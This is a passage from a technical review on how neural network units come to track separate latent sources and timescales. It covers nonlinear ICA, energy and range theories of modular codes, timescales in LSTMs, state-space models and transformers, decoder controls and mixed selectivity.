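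Hyvärinen and Morioka used another kind of temporal structure, sources whose variances change over time. They cut the series into segments and train a network to identify which segment each sample came from. The network can do this well only if its last hidden layer captures how the source distributions differ between segments. That layer then contains linear mixtures of functions of the individual sources, such as their squares, which linear independent component analysis can separate.

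Their 2017 method works for sources whose statistics do not change over time. A network learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive samples from pairs taken from a shuffled sequence. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) discusses the conditions this method requires. Roughly, each source must depend on its own past throughout its range, and this dependence must differ from that of a Gaussian process, however the source's values are rescaled.

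In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt and colleagues started from how objects move in videos. They measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between frames. Most changes were small, but a few were large. They model the change Δ of each source with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\lambda\,|\Delta|^{a}\right)$$

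where a = 2 would be Gaussian and smaller values mean sparser changes. They prove that if a is below 2, the sources are independent, and the learned model has the right form and matches the distribution of pairs of frames, it recovers the sources up to order and sign.

To see why a matters, suppose one source moves by 1 while the other stays still. In an aligned code, the absolute changes add up to 1. In the 45-degree blend, both units move by 0.71, so the total is 1.41. A penalty on absolute changes therefore favours alignment. The squared changes add up to 1 in both codes, so the same penalty on squared changes does not favour alignment. The rate λ is the same for all sources, so this argument works even if they are all equally fast.

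Klindt and colleagues built the absolute penalty (a = 1) into a variational autoencoder called SlowVAE. On masks of pedestrians from driving videos, with frames 0.15 seconds apart on average, its MCC was 0.80, compared with 0.59 for Hyvärinen and Morioka's 2017 method and 0.68 for a third method that learns from pairs of images. On artificial shapes that moved and changed size as objects in real videos do, all three methods scored about 0.5. A version of SlowVAE that penalized squared changes did much worse, as the theory predicts. SlowVAE's assumption of independence doesn't quite hold in the videos, because an object moving towards the camera changes in both position and size.

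More recent work extends these conditions. *Identifiable Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders for Nonlinear and Nonstationary Spatio-Temporal Blind Source Separation* (2025) proves that Gaussian sources can be recovered from a nonlinear mixture, up to order, shift and scale, if the parameters of their dynamics change over time or space. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses changes in the random fluctuations that drive sources in continuous time. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (2026) also considers which observations each source affects, and whether, after a delay, it influences other sources or is only influenced by them.

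All these methods use time order in training, whereas a memoryless autoencoder doesn't, because shuffling the frames leaves its average reconstruction error unchanged. Speed might make the sources recoverable, but minimizing this error doesn't push the network to recover them.

### Why reconstruction leaves a tie

Let a linear autoencoder compute its hidden activity with weights W₁ and its output with weights W₂. Its output is W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix G,

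$$(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

One can therefore recombine the hidden units in any reversible way without changing the error, as long as the output weights are adjusted to compensate. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, 2019) showed that penalising the squared weights of both layers removes most of this freedom but still allows rotations, so this standard penalty is the same for the aligned code and the 45-degree blend.

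Giving each hidden unit a different penalty breaks the tie. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that, at the best solutions, the units line up with the principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most. The principal components may not be the sources, though. For example, if the inputs are a rotated mixture of two sources with equal variance, every direction has the same variance, so the principal components are arbitrary.

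### Unequal memory

Unequal memory coefficients also make hidden units non-interchangeable, but they favour sources by speed rather than variance. Suppose a linear leaky unit receives only one source, with autocorrelation ρᵏ at a delay of k steps. The squared correlation between the unit and the source's current value is

$$r^2 = \frac{1-\alpha^2}{1-\alpha^2\rho^2}$$

With α = 0.6, this is 0.90 for the source with ρ = 0.9 and 0.65 for the source with ρ = 0.2. Memory makes the unit track both sources less accurately, especially the faster-changing one.

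Suppose this leaky unit is paired with a memoryless one, and both sources are reconstructed with the best possible weights. If the memoryless unit carries only the fast source, the total unexplained variance is lowest when the leaky unit carries only the slow one, at 0.10. The total is at least 0.15 if the memoryless unit carries an equal blend, and at least 0.35 if it carries only the slow source. Alignment is therefore the best solution. With two memoryless units, the total is 0 at every rotation, so alignment has no advantage.

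This predicts that a network with unequal memory should align without a reset. Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues found that such a network did worse without a reset than with one. One possible reason is that their training rule left out how weights had acted on earlier inputs, so it might not reach the best solution.

The fast state in their data may be another reason. If it strictly alternates, a leaky unit that receives only this state follows it perfectly, and larger output weights can make up for the unit's reduced amplitude. When the same unit receives only the slow state, lag limits its r² to 0.66. Reconstruction would then be better if the long-memory unit took the fast state and the memoryless unit took the slow one, the opposite of the pairing that raises their score. Input noise reduces this advantage but does not reverse it.

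A better test would redraw each state at random instead of alternating it. If the fast state took a new value every step and the slow state every five steps, the leaky unit's r² would be 0.64 with the fast state and 0.80 with the slow one. The expected pairing would then also give the better reconstruction.

### Non-negative activity and the cost of mixing

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, explain alignment by constraints on activity and weights rather than by speed. They assume that activity can't be negative, like a neuron's firing rate, and that a network minimises its "energy", the average of its summed squared activities. They also penalise large weights, because otherwise the network could reduce its energy trivially by making the activity tiny and the output weights huge.

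Let two independent sources be uniform between −1 and 1, each with variance 1/3. An aligned linear code must add 1 to each source to keep its activity non-negative, so each unit has an energy of 1/3 + 1 and the total is 2.67. In the blended code, the unit (s₁ + s₂)/√2 can be as low as −1.41, so it needs a constant of 1.41, as does the other unit. The total is then 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67. Without the constants, both codes would have a total energy of 0.67, so the preference for alignment comes from the larger constants that blended units need to stay non-negative.

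Their theorem covers independent sources with the same variance and a symmetric range. The network receives a linear mixture in which the sources contribute equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, and it must reconstruct this mixture exactly with output weights of a fixed total size. In every linear code with the lowest energy, each unit then encodes at most one source. Several units may encode the same source, because replacing a unit with four copies at half its activity leaves the energy unchanged. In Ridgeway and Mozer's terms, the predicted code is modular but not necessarily compact.

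To test this, Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent sources. The units specialised when the network had non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and weights, but not when any one of these was missing. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not produce the same result. In deeper networks trained on nonlinearly transformed inputs, the early layers kept the sources mixed and the later ones separated them. Making the hidden activity non-negative also raised the MIG of variational autoencoders trained on images of 3D shapes.

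The restriction to linear codes is important. The published theorem omitted it, and a later correction includes a counterexample that Whittington and colleagues constructed after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error. It uses four units for two blended signals, with one unit carrying the positive part of each signal and another its negative part:

$$z = \big(\max(u,0),\ \max(v,0),\ \max(-u,0),\ \max(-v,0)\big), \qquad u=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\quad v=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

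Subtracting the matching parts recovers u and v. No unit needs a constant, so the energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with output weights of the same size. No non-negative code with output weights of that size has a lower energy. But the energy is also 0.67 if u and v are the sources, or any other rotation of them. Once the code can split signals in this way, non-negativity and energy no longer distinguish the sources from their rotations in this example.

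Many ordinary networks can form such a code because they set negative drives to 0. The evidence for alignment in those networks therefore comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

### Which combinations of values occur

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the assumption of independent sources with a weaker one. Mixing uses a lot of energy when both sources can reach their lowest values together, because the constant must offset the sum of the two minima. If that combination never occurs, a smaller constant is enough and mixing may save energy.

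They study linear autoencoders that reconstruct the sources exactly, with non-negative activity, penalties on activity and weights, and more hidden units than sources. Subtract each source's average and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is no farther from 0 than its maximum. For two sources, the best code is aligned if and only if

$$\big(\min(w_1s_1+w_2s_2)\big)^2 + 2w_1w_2\,\text{Cov}(s_1,s_2) > (w_1\min s_1)^2+(w_2\min s_2)^2$$

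for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. The left side reflects the cost of a mixed unit, and the right side the cost of splitting it in two. How heavily the network penalises weights relative to activity makes no difference.

When two sources are independent and uniform, their values fill a square. Cutting all four corners equally leaves the sources uncorrelated, and the best code stays aligned with them until the square becomes a regular octagon, which removes about 17% of its area. With larger cuts, a code that mixes the sources has lower energy. When only the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1 remains, the aligned code has an energy of 2.33, while the code that mixes them at 45 degrees has an energy of 1.33. So the best code for uncorrelated sources isn't always aligned. It can also be aligned when the sources are strongly correlated, as long as every combination of their extreme values occurs.

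In the conversation video, a wide-open mouth might rarely occur with a head turned fully away, which would only make the sources correlated. If the two never occurred together, a unit that blended mouth and outline could be more efficient than separate units.

Dorrell and colleagues found support for the theory in nonlinear networks as well as linear autoencoders. In the linear case, removing a single data point switched the best code from aligned to mixed. They also trained nonlinear networks to report the position of a lit pixel, to reproduce source values, and to encode images. Removing extreme combinations of source values disrupted specialisation much more than removing data from the middle or adding a similar amount of dependence between sources while keeping the extremes.

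Their recurrent networks are especially relevant to fast and slow sources, because each network had to produce two oscillations of different frequencies. When one frequency was an exact multiple of the other, the units mixed them. With a ratio of 2, cos 2ωt is 1 whenever cos ωt is −1, so the two never reach their minimum together. When the ratio was irrational, or a fraction such as 3/2, different units carried different frequencies. Units can therefore mix two sources that differ greatly in speed, even though they align with single sources when the difference is smaller.

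Range and independence also lead to different predictions about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one experiment these cells still encoded only position after researchers introduced rewards, and in another they encoded both position and reward. Reward and position were statistically dependent in both, so independence can't explain the difference. But only the first experiment allowed every combination of reward and position. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the pattern in networks that explored simulated rooms. Separate units tracked position and reward, except when every room had its rewards in the same fixed places.

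The condition concerns only which combinations occur, not how often, so it can fail when reconstruction is imperfect. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of only 1%. With a strong penalty on errors, the code was aligned. With a weaker penalty, the network reconstructed the rare corner poorly and mixed the sources, which used less energy.

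In the data of Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues, all eight combinations of the fast, medium and slow states occur within 30 steps, even if the states strictly alternate. If their training also kept activity and weights small, the range theory would favour an aligned code in all five kinds of network, including the memoryless one, but would not predict which unit follows which source. This is another reason to rescore those networks with one-to-one matching, although the theorem assumes more hidden units than they had.

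*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extended the condition to sources that reach the network through any invertible linear mixture. If two sources affect the inputs in similar or opposite ways, the penalty on weights encourages the network to encode them in similar or opposite ways too. This can switch the best code from separating the sources to mixing them, or the reverse. The condition therefore depends on how the sources are mixed in the inputs as well as on their range.

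These theorems describe the best code, which training may not reach. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington show that in many such problems, every local optimum is a global optimum when one describes a code by the similarities between its responses to different inputs. Their proof requires more hidden units than data points, so it does not cover a network with three hidden units and a long stream of data.

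## Do units in larger recurrent networks divide by timescale?

Trained recurrent networks often contain a few hidden units that retain information for much longer than the rest. There is less evidence that these units track slow latent sources. The clearest evidence comes from a network whose designers built in fast and slow units. Studies of networks that develop long memories during training have mostly measured how long units retain information rather than what information they retain.

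### Two populations and five sources

Hummos and colleagues built a difference in speed into a network called NeuraGEM, which predicts the next value of its input. Its main part is an LSTM with 32 units, whose connection weights change slowly. A few extra units, called Z units, turn parts of the LSTM up or down. The Z units don't receive the input. Their activity moves at every step in the direction that reduces the prediction error ε, and it also decays towards 0:

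$$Z(n+1) = (1-d)\,Z(n) - a\,\frac{\partial \varepsilon}{\partial Z}$$

Here a is the update rate and d is the decay rate, so 1 − d acts as a leaky unit's memory coefficient.

Hummos and colleagues used two populations of Z units to test several timescales at once. The fast population had an update rate of 1.0 and a decay rate of 0.3, and the slow population had rates of 0.5 and 0.15. A constant error signal would therefore bring both to the same level, but the fast one would get there sooner. The input consisted of five numbers, each a noisy reading of a different latent source. The five sources switched independently between 0.2 and 0.8 at random times, on average every 20, 60, 80, 120 and 160 steps.

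After training, the fast population aligned most strongly with the sources that switched often, and the slow population with those that switched rarely. The populations divided the sources by speed but did not fully un-mix them, because two populations shared five sources.

Without new prediction errors, activity in both populations decays faster than the sources change. The fast population loses half its activity in about two steps and the slow one in a little over four, while even the fastest source stays the same for 20 steps on average. The Z units therefore need continuing prediction errors to keep following a source.

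Leaky averaging alone would not explain why the fast population favoured fast sources. If each population took a leaky average of all five sources with equal weights, both would correlate most strongly with the slowest source. The correlation with the fastest source would be 83% as high as the correlation with the slowest in the fast population, and 68% as high in the slow population.

Learning is the obvious explanation for this pattern, but the correction for chance may also contribute. Slow signals correlate more strongly by chance, so Hummos and colleagues adjusted each score using the average chance correlation from 200 circular shifts. If they subtracted average absolute values, the adjustment would lower the scores of slow sources more. It would also overcorrect, because chance lowers a strong correlation as often as it raises it. Leaky averaging and this subtraction could together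 produce a faint version of the pattern in a recording of about 1,000 steps, but not in a much longer recording. Scoring the network before training would show how much learning added.

Better tracking was associated with lower prediction error. The correlation between tracking and error was −0.41 (p = 0.009) for the fast population and the two fastest sources, and −0.31 (p = 0.059) for the slow population and the two slowest sources. Tracking accounts for about 17% and 9% of the variance in error, respectively. Each correlation pools two sources that switch at different rates, and frequent switching itself raises the error, so part of the relationship may reflect differences between the sources.

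Hummos and colleagues write that the specialisation was "not imposed by the architecture or by supervision". This is fair as a description of the pairing, since the design didn't link either population to a particular source. But the design did include one fast and one slow population, so the network only had to sort the sources between them. Each source also had its own input, so the network never had to separate a mixture. The small autoencoders of Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues also had a separate input for each source, but there the resets seem to have tied units to sources in advance.

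Another of their experiments shows that a unit's speed does not determine which source it follows. The network received six-step sequences, called stories, from one of two hidden contexts. One transition in each story revealed the context, and a later one was random. When the context stayed the same for 40 stories in a row, the Z units tracked it. When the context alternated with every story, they tracked the random transition instead, which happened to have some weak structure over time. The Z units had the same update and decay rates in both cases, so the change was due to the order of the stories.

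### When built-in differences disappear

Units with different time constants do not always differ in how fast their activity changes. *A reservoir of timescales emerges in recurrent circuits with heterogeneous neural assemblies* describes large, untrained networks with random connections, in which half the units had a fast time constant and half a slow one. Lengthening the slow constant slowed the whole network, but the two halves had almost the same activity timescale. A likely reason is that the units get most of their input from one another, so the slow half slows the fast half too. Trained networks don't necessarily show the full difference either. In *Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity* (2025), built-in time constants of 10 and 1 gave activity timescales of about 38 and 23.

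In the random networks, the strength of each unit's connection to itself affected its activity timescale far more than its time constant did. Units with strong self-connections stayed near a high or low level for long periods before switching, and activity timescales ranged over several orders of magnitude. The effect required input from the rest of the network, since strengthening a unit's self-connection no longer lengthened its timescale when the unit received only white noise.

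Units in these networks also divided the input by timescale. When the input contained many frequencies, units with slow activity followed its slow components more closely, and units with fast activity followed the fast ones. The networks were untrained, so this division came entirely from their dynamics.

### Language models with assigned timescales

LSTMs were a standard architecture for language models before transformers largely replaced them. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell and a forget gate f, which sets how much of the cell's content carries over to the next step. The gate acts as a memory coefficient that can change with the input. If f stays constant and the cell receives nothing new, its content shrinks by a factor of e every T steps, where T = −1/ln f.

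Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, assigned these timescales in advance by fixing one constant in each unit's forget gate. They chose the timescales to match language, in which the information one word carries about another falls roughly as a power of the distance t between them, t^(−d). A single unit's memory falls exponentially, which is much faster over long distances. Between 10 and 100 words, t^(−0.56) falls by a factor of 3.6, but the memory of a unit with a timescale of 10 words falls by a factor of about 8,100.

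Many units with different timescales can together approximate the slower decline. Mahto and colleagues derived the distribution P(T) that this requires:

$$(t+1)^{-d} = \int_0^\infty P(T)\,e^{-t/T}\,dT, \qquad P(T) = \frac{T^{-d-1}e^{-1/T}}{\Gamma(d)}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an inverse gamma distribution, with many short timescales and a long tail. They used it to assign timescales to the 1,150 units in the second of the network's three layers. About 80% of these units had timescales below 20 words, and the rest ranged into the thousands. The timescales measured after training correlated strongly with the assigned ones.

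They compared this network with an ordinary LSTM of the same size by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Lower values are better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the results depended on how often a word had occurred in training:

| Occurrences in training text | Ordinary LSTM | Assigned timescales | Reduction |
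|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 | none |
| 1,000–10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 | 2.3% |
| 100–1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 | 4.4% |
| Under 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 | 6.7% |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 | 2.8% |

The rarest words benefited most, by 6.7% on both collections of text. Mahto and colleagues had predicted this from earlier evidence that common words, many of them grammatical, depend mostly on the last few words, while rare words depend more on distant context. The network also did better on an artificial language of nested brackets, where it had to predict which type of bracket could close next. It got 93.8% of sequences entirely right, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary LSTM, and the advantage came from sequences with more than 75 steps between matching brackets.

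Mahto and colleagues sorted the second layer's units by assigned timescale and switched them off 50 at a time to see which words each group helped predict. Removing units with timescales of 20 to 300 words did the most damage to predictions of rare words. Removing those with timescales of 5 to 10 words mainly affected words of medium frequency, and removing the shortest-timescale units affected the most common words.

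Units with different timescales therefore contributed differently to the predictions. But word frequency is not a latent source. A long-memory unit that helps to predict rare words might track the topic of the text, or it might only retain a trace of a name from fifty words earlier. To tell which, one would have to compare the unit's activity with both.

### Timescales that develop in training

The ordinary LSTM in the same study developed a spread of timescales by itself. Its weights and gate constants started close to 0, so every forget gate started near 0.5 and every timescale near 1.4 words. After training on the Penn Treebank, the timescales ranged up to 150 words, although more than 90% were still below 10.

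Mahto and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on artificial text in which each word depended only on the word before it. The units' timescales clustered around 0.5 words, which corresponds to a forget gate value of about 0.14. Training therefore lengthened some units' memory when the data made memory useful and shortened it when they did not, which is good evidence that the spread in timescales came from the data and not just the architecture.

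The learned timescales fitted an inverse gamma distribution with d = 1.4, whereas the assigned ones used d = 0.56, which Mahto and colleagues chose after trying several values. The lower value gives a heavier tail, so more units have long memory. Since the network with assigned timescales predicted better, ordinary training seems to have produced fewer long-memory units than would have been useful.

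A forget gate describes only a unit's own memory. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured how long earlier text affects a unit by any route, including its connections with other units. They used an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 units and 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*:

1. Split each sentence at a comma followed by "and", and run the network on the whole sentence.
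2. Replace the first part with a passage from elsewhere in the novel, and run the network again. Repeat this with 30 different passages.
3. At each word of the unchanged second part, compute how much each unit's activity differs between the original and the altered versions.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the differences, and take the number of words until they have halved as the unit's timescale.

From the split onwards, every version has the same input, so any remaining difference in a unit's activation must come from the earlier text. This is an advantage over autocorrelation, which can make a memoryless unit look slow if its input changes slowly.

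Chien and colleagues could measure timescales for 635 second-layer units. About 70% of these had timescales under 3 words, and about 13% had timescales over 7. A leaky unit's activity halves in three steps if its memory coefficient is 0.79 and in seven if it is 0.91. With α = 0.6, the longest memory in the small autoencoders, it halves in 1.4 steps, so such a unit would belong to the short-timescale majority here. The measurements were fairly stable, since timescales from the novel and from Wikipedia text had a correlation of 0.82. An LSTM that read single characters showed a similar pattern, with under 15% of its units having timescales over 10 characters.

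Earlier work had identified what a few of the units do. Two of them carry information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and they had timescales of about 3 words. A third tracks the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure. Its timescale was about 7 words, which ranked only 64th in the layer. Researchers had discovered that these units track something specific by comparing them with grammatical variables, not by measuring their timescales. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that almost all the long-timescale units have no known function.

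The network had also learned something like a reset. When the altered text ended with a full stop instead of a comma, most units' timescales fell to nearly 0. Such resets can make timescales computed from average forget gates misleading. If a gate stays at 0.99 for nine words and drops to 0 on the tenth, its average is 0.89, which suggests a timescale of about 9 words. But the unit retains over 90% of its content until the drop and then loses everything.

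### Controllers and integrators

Chien and colleagues also found that units with longer timescales had more strong connections to the gates of other units in the layer, with a correlation of 0.31. They labeled nine units that were densely connected with each other "controllers", and ten units with long timescales and connection patterns close to the average "integrators".

They switched off each group and compared the drop in the probability given to the correct next word with the drop after switching off as many random units:

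| Units switched off | Effect on all words | Effect on the last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 controllers | more harm than random units (4.85) | less harm (0.67) |
| 10 integrators | less harm than random units (2.50) | more harm (0.34) |

The numbers in brackets are differences measured in standard deviations across 100 text samples. The integrators' effect on final words fits the idea that they accumulate context over a sentence, but it is the smallest of the four effects. The standard deviations reflect variation between text samples within one network, so they do not show whether the effects would recur in another network or with a different set of random units.

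The link between timescale and connectivity did not fully replicate in other models. The character-level LSTM had a similar correlation of 0.24 but no integrators. The correlation was −0.05 in an LSTM with 100 units per layer and −0.10 in a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. These last two networks predicted text much less well than the original (perplexities of 99 and 118, compared with 52), so their size or training may explain the difference. All four models had a small minority of long-timescale units. In the GRU, this minority was smaller after about 10 rounds of training than after 30, which suggests that long timescales emerge gradually as the network learns.

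### Long memory without a slow source

A network can also hold information for a long time even if no unit has a long memory of its own. Suppose two memoryless units each receive 0.9 times the other's previous activity, and both start at 1. Their activity is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and 0.35 after ten. Cutting the connections erases the memory at the next step.

Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum*, tested when networks use connections for memory and when they use the units themselves. Each network had 500 units with trainable time constants τ. A unit's memory coefficient is 1 − 1/τ, so a unit with τ = 1 has no memory of its own. The input was a sequence of bits. In one task, the network had to compare the current bit with the one N − 1 steps earlier. In the other, it had to report at every step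 whether the last N bits contained an odd number of ones.

Training increased N step by step in two ways. "Single-head" networks had to solve the task only for the current N, while "multi-head" networks had a separate output for every N so far and had to keep them all correct. Single-head networks lengthened their units' time constants as N grew, and did much worse when the time constants were fixed. Multi-head networks got their long timescales from their connections. Their time constants shrank towards 1, and fixing them all at 1 did not hurt performance.

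The multi-head networks also performed better, reaching N = 100 on both tasks, while single-head networks reached about 35 on the odd-or-even task and 90 on the comparison task. One plausible reason is that a leaky unit blends successive bits, whereas a network that must produce an output for every N has to keep them separate. When each bit lasted for several steps, the time constants in multi-head networks approached that duration, so the units seemed to use their own memory only to take in the current bit.

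Switching off units confirmed the difference. For N = 30, removing the 20 units with the longest time constants damaged single-head networks far more than removing the 20 with the shortest. In multi-head networks, removing the 20 with the shortest time constants did more damage. Swapping earlier text would not reveal this difference, because it measures the total effect of the past. Using both text swapping and forget-gate averages on the same LSTM would help show which units get their long timescales from connections.

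Khajehabdollahi and colleagues measured the networks' timescales using independent random bits as input, so there was no slow source for the slow activity to track. The networks had become slow because the task required them to retain earlier bits. A long timescale may therefore reflect what a network has to remember, even if nothing in its input changes slowly.

Research on brains supports the same conclusion. Zeraati and colleagues distinguish a neuron's intrinsic timescale, measured in spontaneous activity, from its response timescale, measured while a stimulus or task drives it. Both are longer in areas further from the senses, but the two are not correlated at the level of single neurons. Among the artificial networks they review, some with trainable time constants recovered the timescales of the process that generated the data. In others, longer and more varied time constants improved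 performance without matching the timescales of the task.

A recurrent network can also learn fast and slow regularities without its units obviously dividing by timescale. Smith, Thompson-Schill and Schapiro (2024), in *Rapid learning of temporal dependencies at multiple timescales*, trained a GRU with a single layer of 150 hidden units to predict where a target would appear next in eight versions of a game. A fast rule determined which location followed which, and a slow rule determined which set of locations the target used in each half of the game. The network learned both rules at the same time, though it learned the fast one better. Its overall hidden activity came to group the games by both rules. Because Smith and colleagues compared patterns across the whole layer, their results don't show whether different units tracked different rules.

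### State-space models and transformers

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks in which memory is easier to inspect. Zeraati and colleagues explain that many of them update their internal state with a diagonal matrix, so each element of the state has its own decay rate. Designers usually choose a range of rates before training, which makes it hard to tell whether a spread of timescales developed during training or was there from the start.

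*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports that in a trained model with 50 hidden units, some units oscillated quickly during a delay while others changed slowly and smoothly, much like certain neurons in the brain. But the speeds followed the order set by HiPPO, a method for setting the starting weights that gives units later in the list lower frequencies. Training evidently preserved this order, so the differences in speed are not evidence that the model developed a division by timescale.

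In Mamba, a state-space language model, the timescale also changes with the input. An element's memory coefficient is e^(Δa), where a is a negative number learned for that element and Δ is a step size that the model computes from the current input. With a = −0.1, the coefficient is 0.90 when Δ is 1 and 0.61 when Δ is 5. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) finds that different layers process information at different timescales, through both their learned decay rates and these variable steps. Because the steps vary, a single number per unit can only summarise its memory, as with the forget gates of an LSTM.

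*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) comes closest to following up the LSTM ablations. It identifies channels with long memory, which were especially common in layer 17. Disabling the forget gates of such channels in the three layers with the most of them made the model worse at recalling earlier input, and the damage grew with input length. The model thus used these channels to retain information, but the result does not show that a given channel follows one slowly changing source.

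Mamba's dynamics also depend on more than its explicit memory. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) separates the memory in the model's internal state from the slower dynamics of a whole block of the network, much as Khajehabdollahi and colleagues separated units from connections. It measures trained models, mainly a 370-million-parameter version of Mamba, so it doesn't show how either kind of memory develops.

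Transformers have no recurrent state of this kind. Their attention heads take a weighted average of information from earlier positions in the text. If a head weights the last 100 positions equally, its output is a moving average, and its autocorrelation at a delay of one position is 0.99 even if the positions are independent. Units that receive this output can therefore vary slowly without a slow source, as leaky units driven by noise do.

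*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) combines several such heads in GPT-2 Small, an early transformer language model. These heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on the content of each word, and the paper approximates their joint effect as a linear summary of the surrounding text. It uses this summary to find first-layer neurons whose activity depends on interpretable properties of that text. Relating each neuron to a particular property of its context comes closer to showing tracking than measuring its timescale does.

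## What if a source is spread over many units?

A layer can represent a source that none of its units tracks, as the 64-unit code in the first section showed. Low selectivity is therefore no evidence that a source is missing. To test whether it is missing, researchers have to examine combinations of units.

### Linear decoding and its controls

A linear decoder predicts the source s(n) from the activities of m units:

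$$\hat s(n) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,h_i(n)$$

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant c that give the smallest squared error on one recording, then measure R² on another. If the source is a category, such as a topic, they fit a classifier and measure its accuracy instead.

The second recording is needed because the decoder has one weight for every unit, so it can overfit the first. With 500 units and 400 recorded steps, it can almost always fit any sequence perfectly, even random numbers. When signals are slow, overfitting occurs with far fewer units. Ten units unrelated to a source explain about 1% of its variance on average in 1,000 independent samples, but roughly 20% in the earlier example, where 1,000 steps of slow signals were equivalent to only about 51 independent samples. As with single units, the second recording therefore needs a newly drawn source sequence.

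Decoder scores need an untrained network as a baseline, just as single-unit scores do, because random weights can preserve information from the input. In the small autoencoders of Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues, for example, a decoder could usually recover all three states, apart from noise, from three memoryless linear units with random weights.

A third control tests whether a decoder's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A decoder can learn these labels only by memorising them. They define the decoder's selectivity (a different quantity from a unit's selectivity) as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On part-of-speech tagging, linear decoders were more selective than small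 neural networks of similar accuracy.

Control labels can also rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains decoders to tell successful from failed hidden states in a language model's written reasoning. A decoder could do this using only a state's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A decoder trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how often states at each position are successful. All 50 decoders trained on the real labels beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a slow source, the freshly drawn sequences described earlier can serve as control labels.

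Not everyone accepts these controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions penalising a decoder for memorising, and argues that a simple decoder may miss information that a more complex one would find. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control labels dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the decoder, so the difference between accuracy on real labels and on control labels is hard to compare across networks.

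### What a decoder can find that the network ignores

A decoder is fitted using the true source values, which the network doesn't receive, so the decoder can find weights that no later layer has learned. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear decoder trained on a language model's final layer picked out the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials the model had got wrong, about 37 times the chance rate. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses decodable information by removing it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

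The decoder's weights are also poor evidence about which units carry the source. Suppose one unit's activity is s + z and another's is z, where s is the source and z is a fluctuation unrelated to it. The best decoder subtracts the second unit from the first, so both get weights of the same size. But the second unit is uncorrelated with the source and only helps by canceling the fluctuation.

### Mixed selectivity

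Neuroscientists often find neurons that respond to several variables at once. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) called this mixed selectivity in their work on the prefrontal cortex during a complex task. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that the term now usually means nonlinear mixing, in which a neuron's response to one variable depends on the value of another. The main claimed benefit of mixed selectivity is that a simple readout can compute more functions of the variables, and only nonlinear mixing provides this.

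Let s₁ and s₂ each be 0 or 1, and suppose the output should be 1 only when they differ. A weighted sum of the two has the form c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. Its values for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do its values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first pair should add up to 2 and the second to 0, so no weights work. Units that mix s₁ and s₂ linearly don't help, because any weighted sum of them has the same form. Now add a unit that is active only when both variables are 1. Its activity is s₁s₂, and the readout is

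$$s_1 + s_2 - 2\,s_1s_2$$

which is correct for all four inputs. With this third unit, a weighted sum can produce any set of outputs for the four combinations.

Some animals seem to use such neurons. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, animals had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to choose left or right, following the same rule as the example above. A relatively small number of neurons that mixed memory and vision nonlinearly accurately signaled the rewarded side. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found such neurons more often in the prefrontal than in the parietal cortex of macaques doing a working memory task. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also make the representation more reliable, even when the task doesn't require combining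 the variables.

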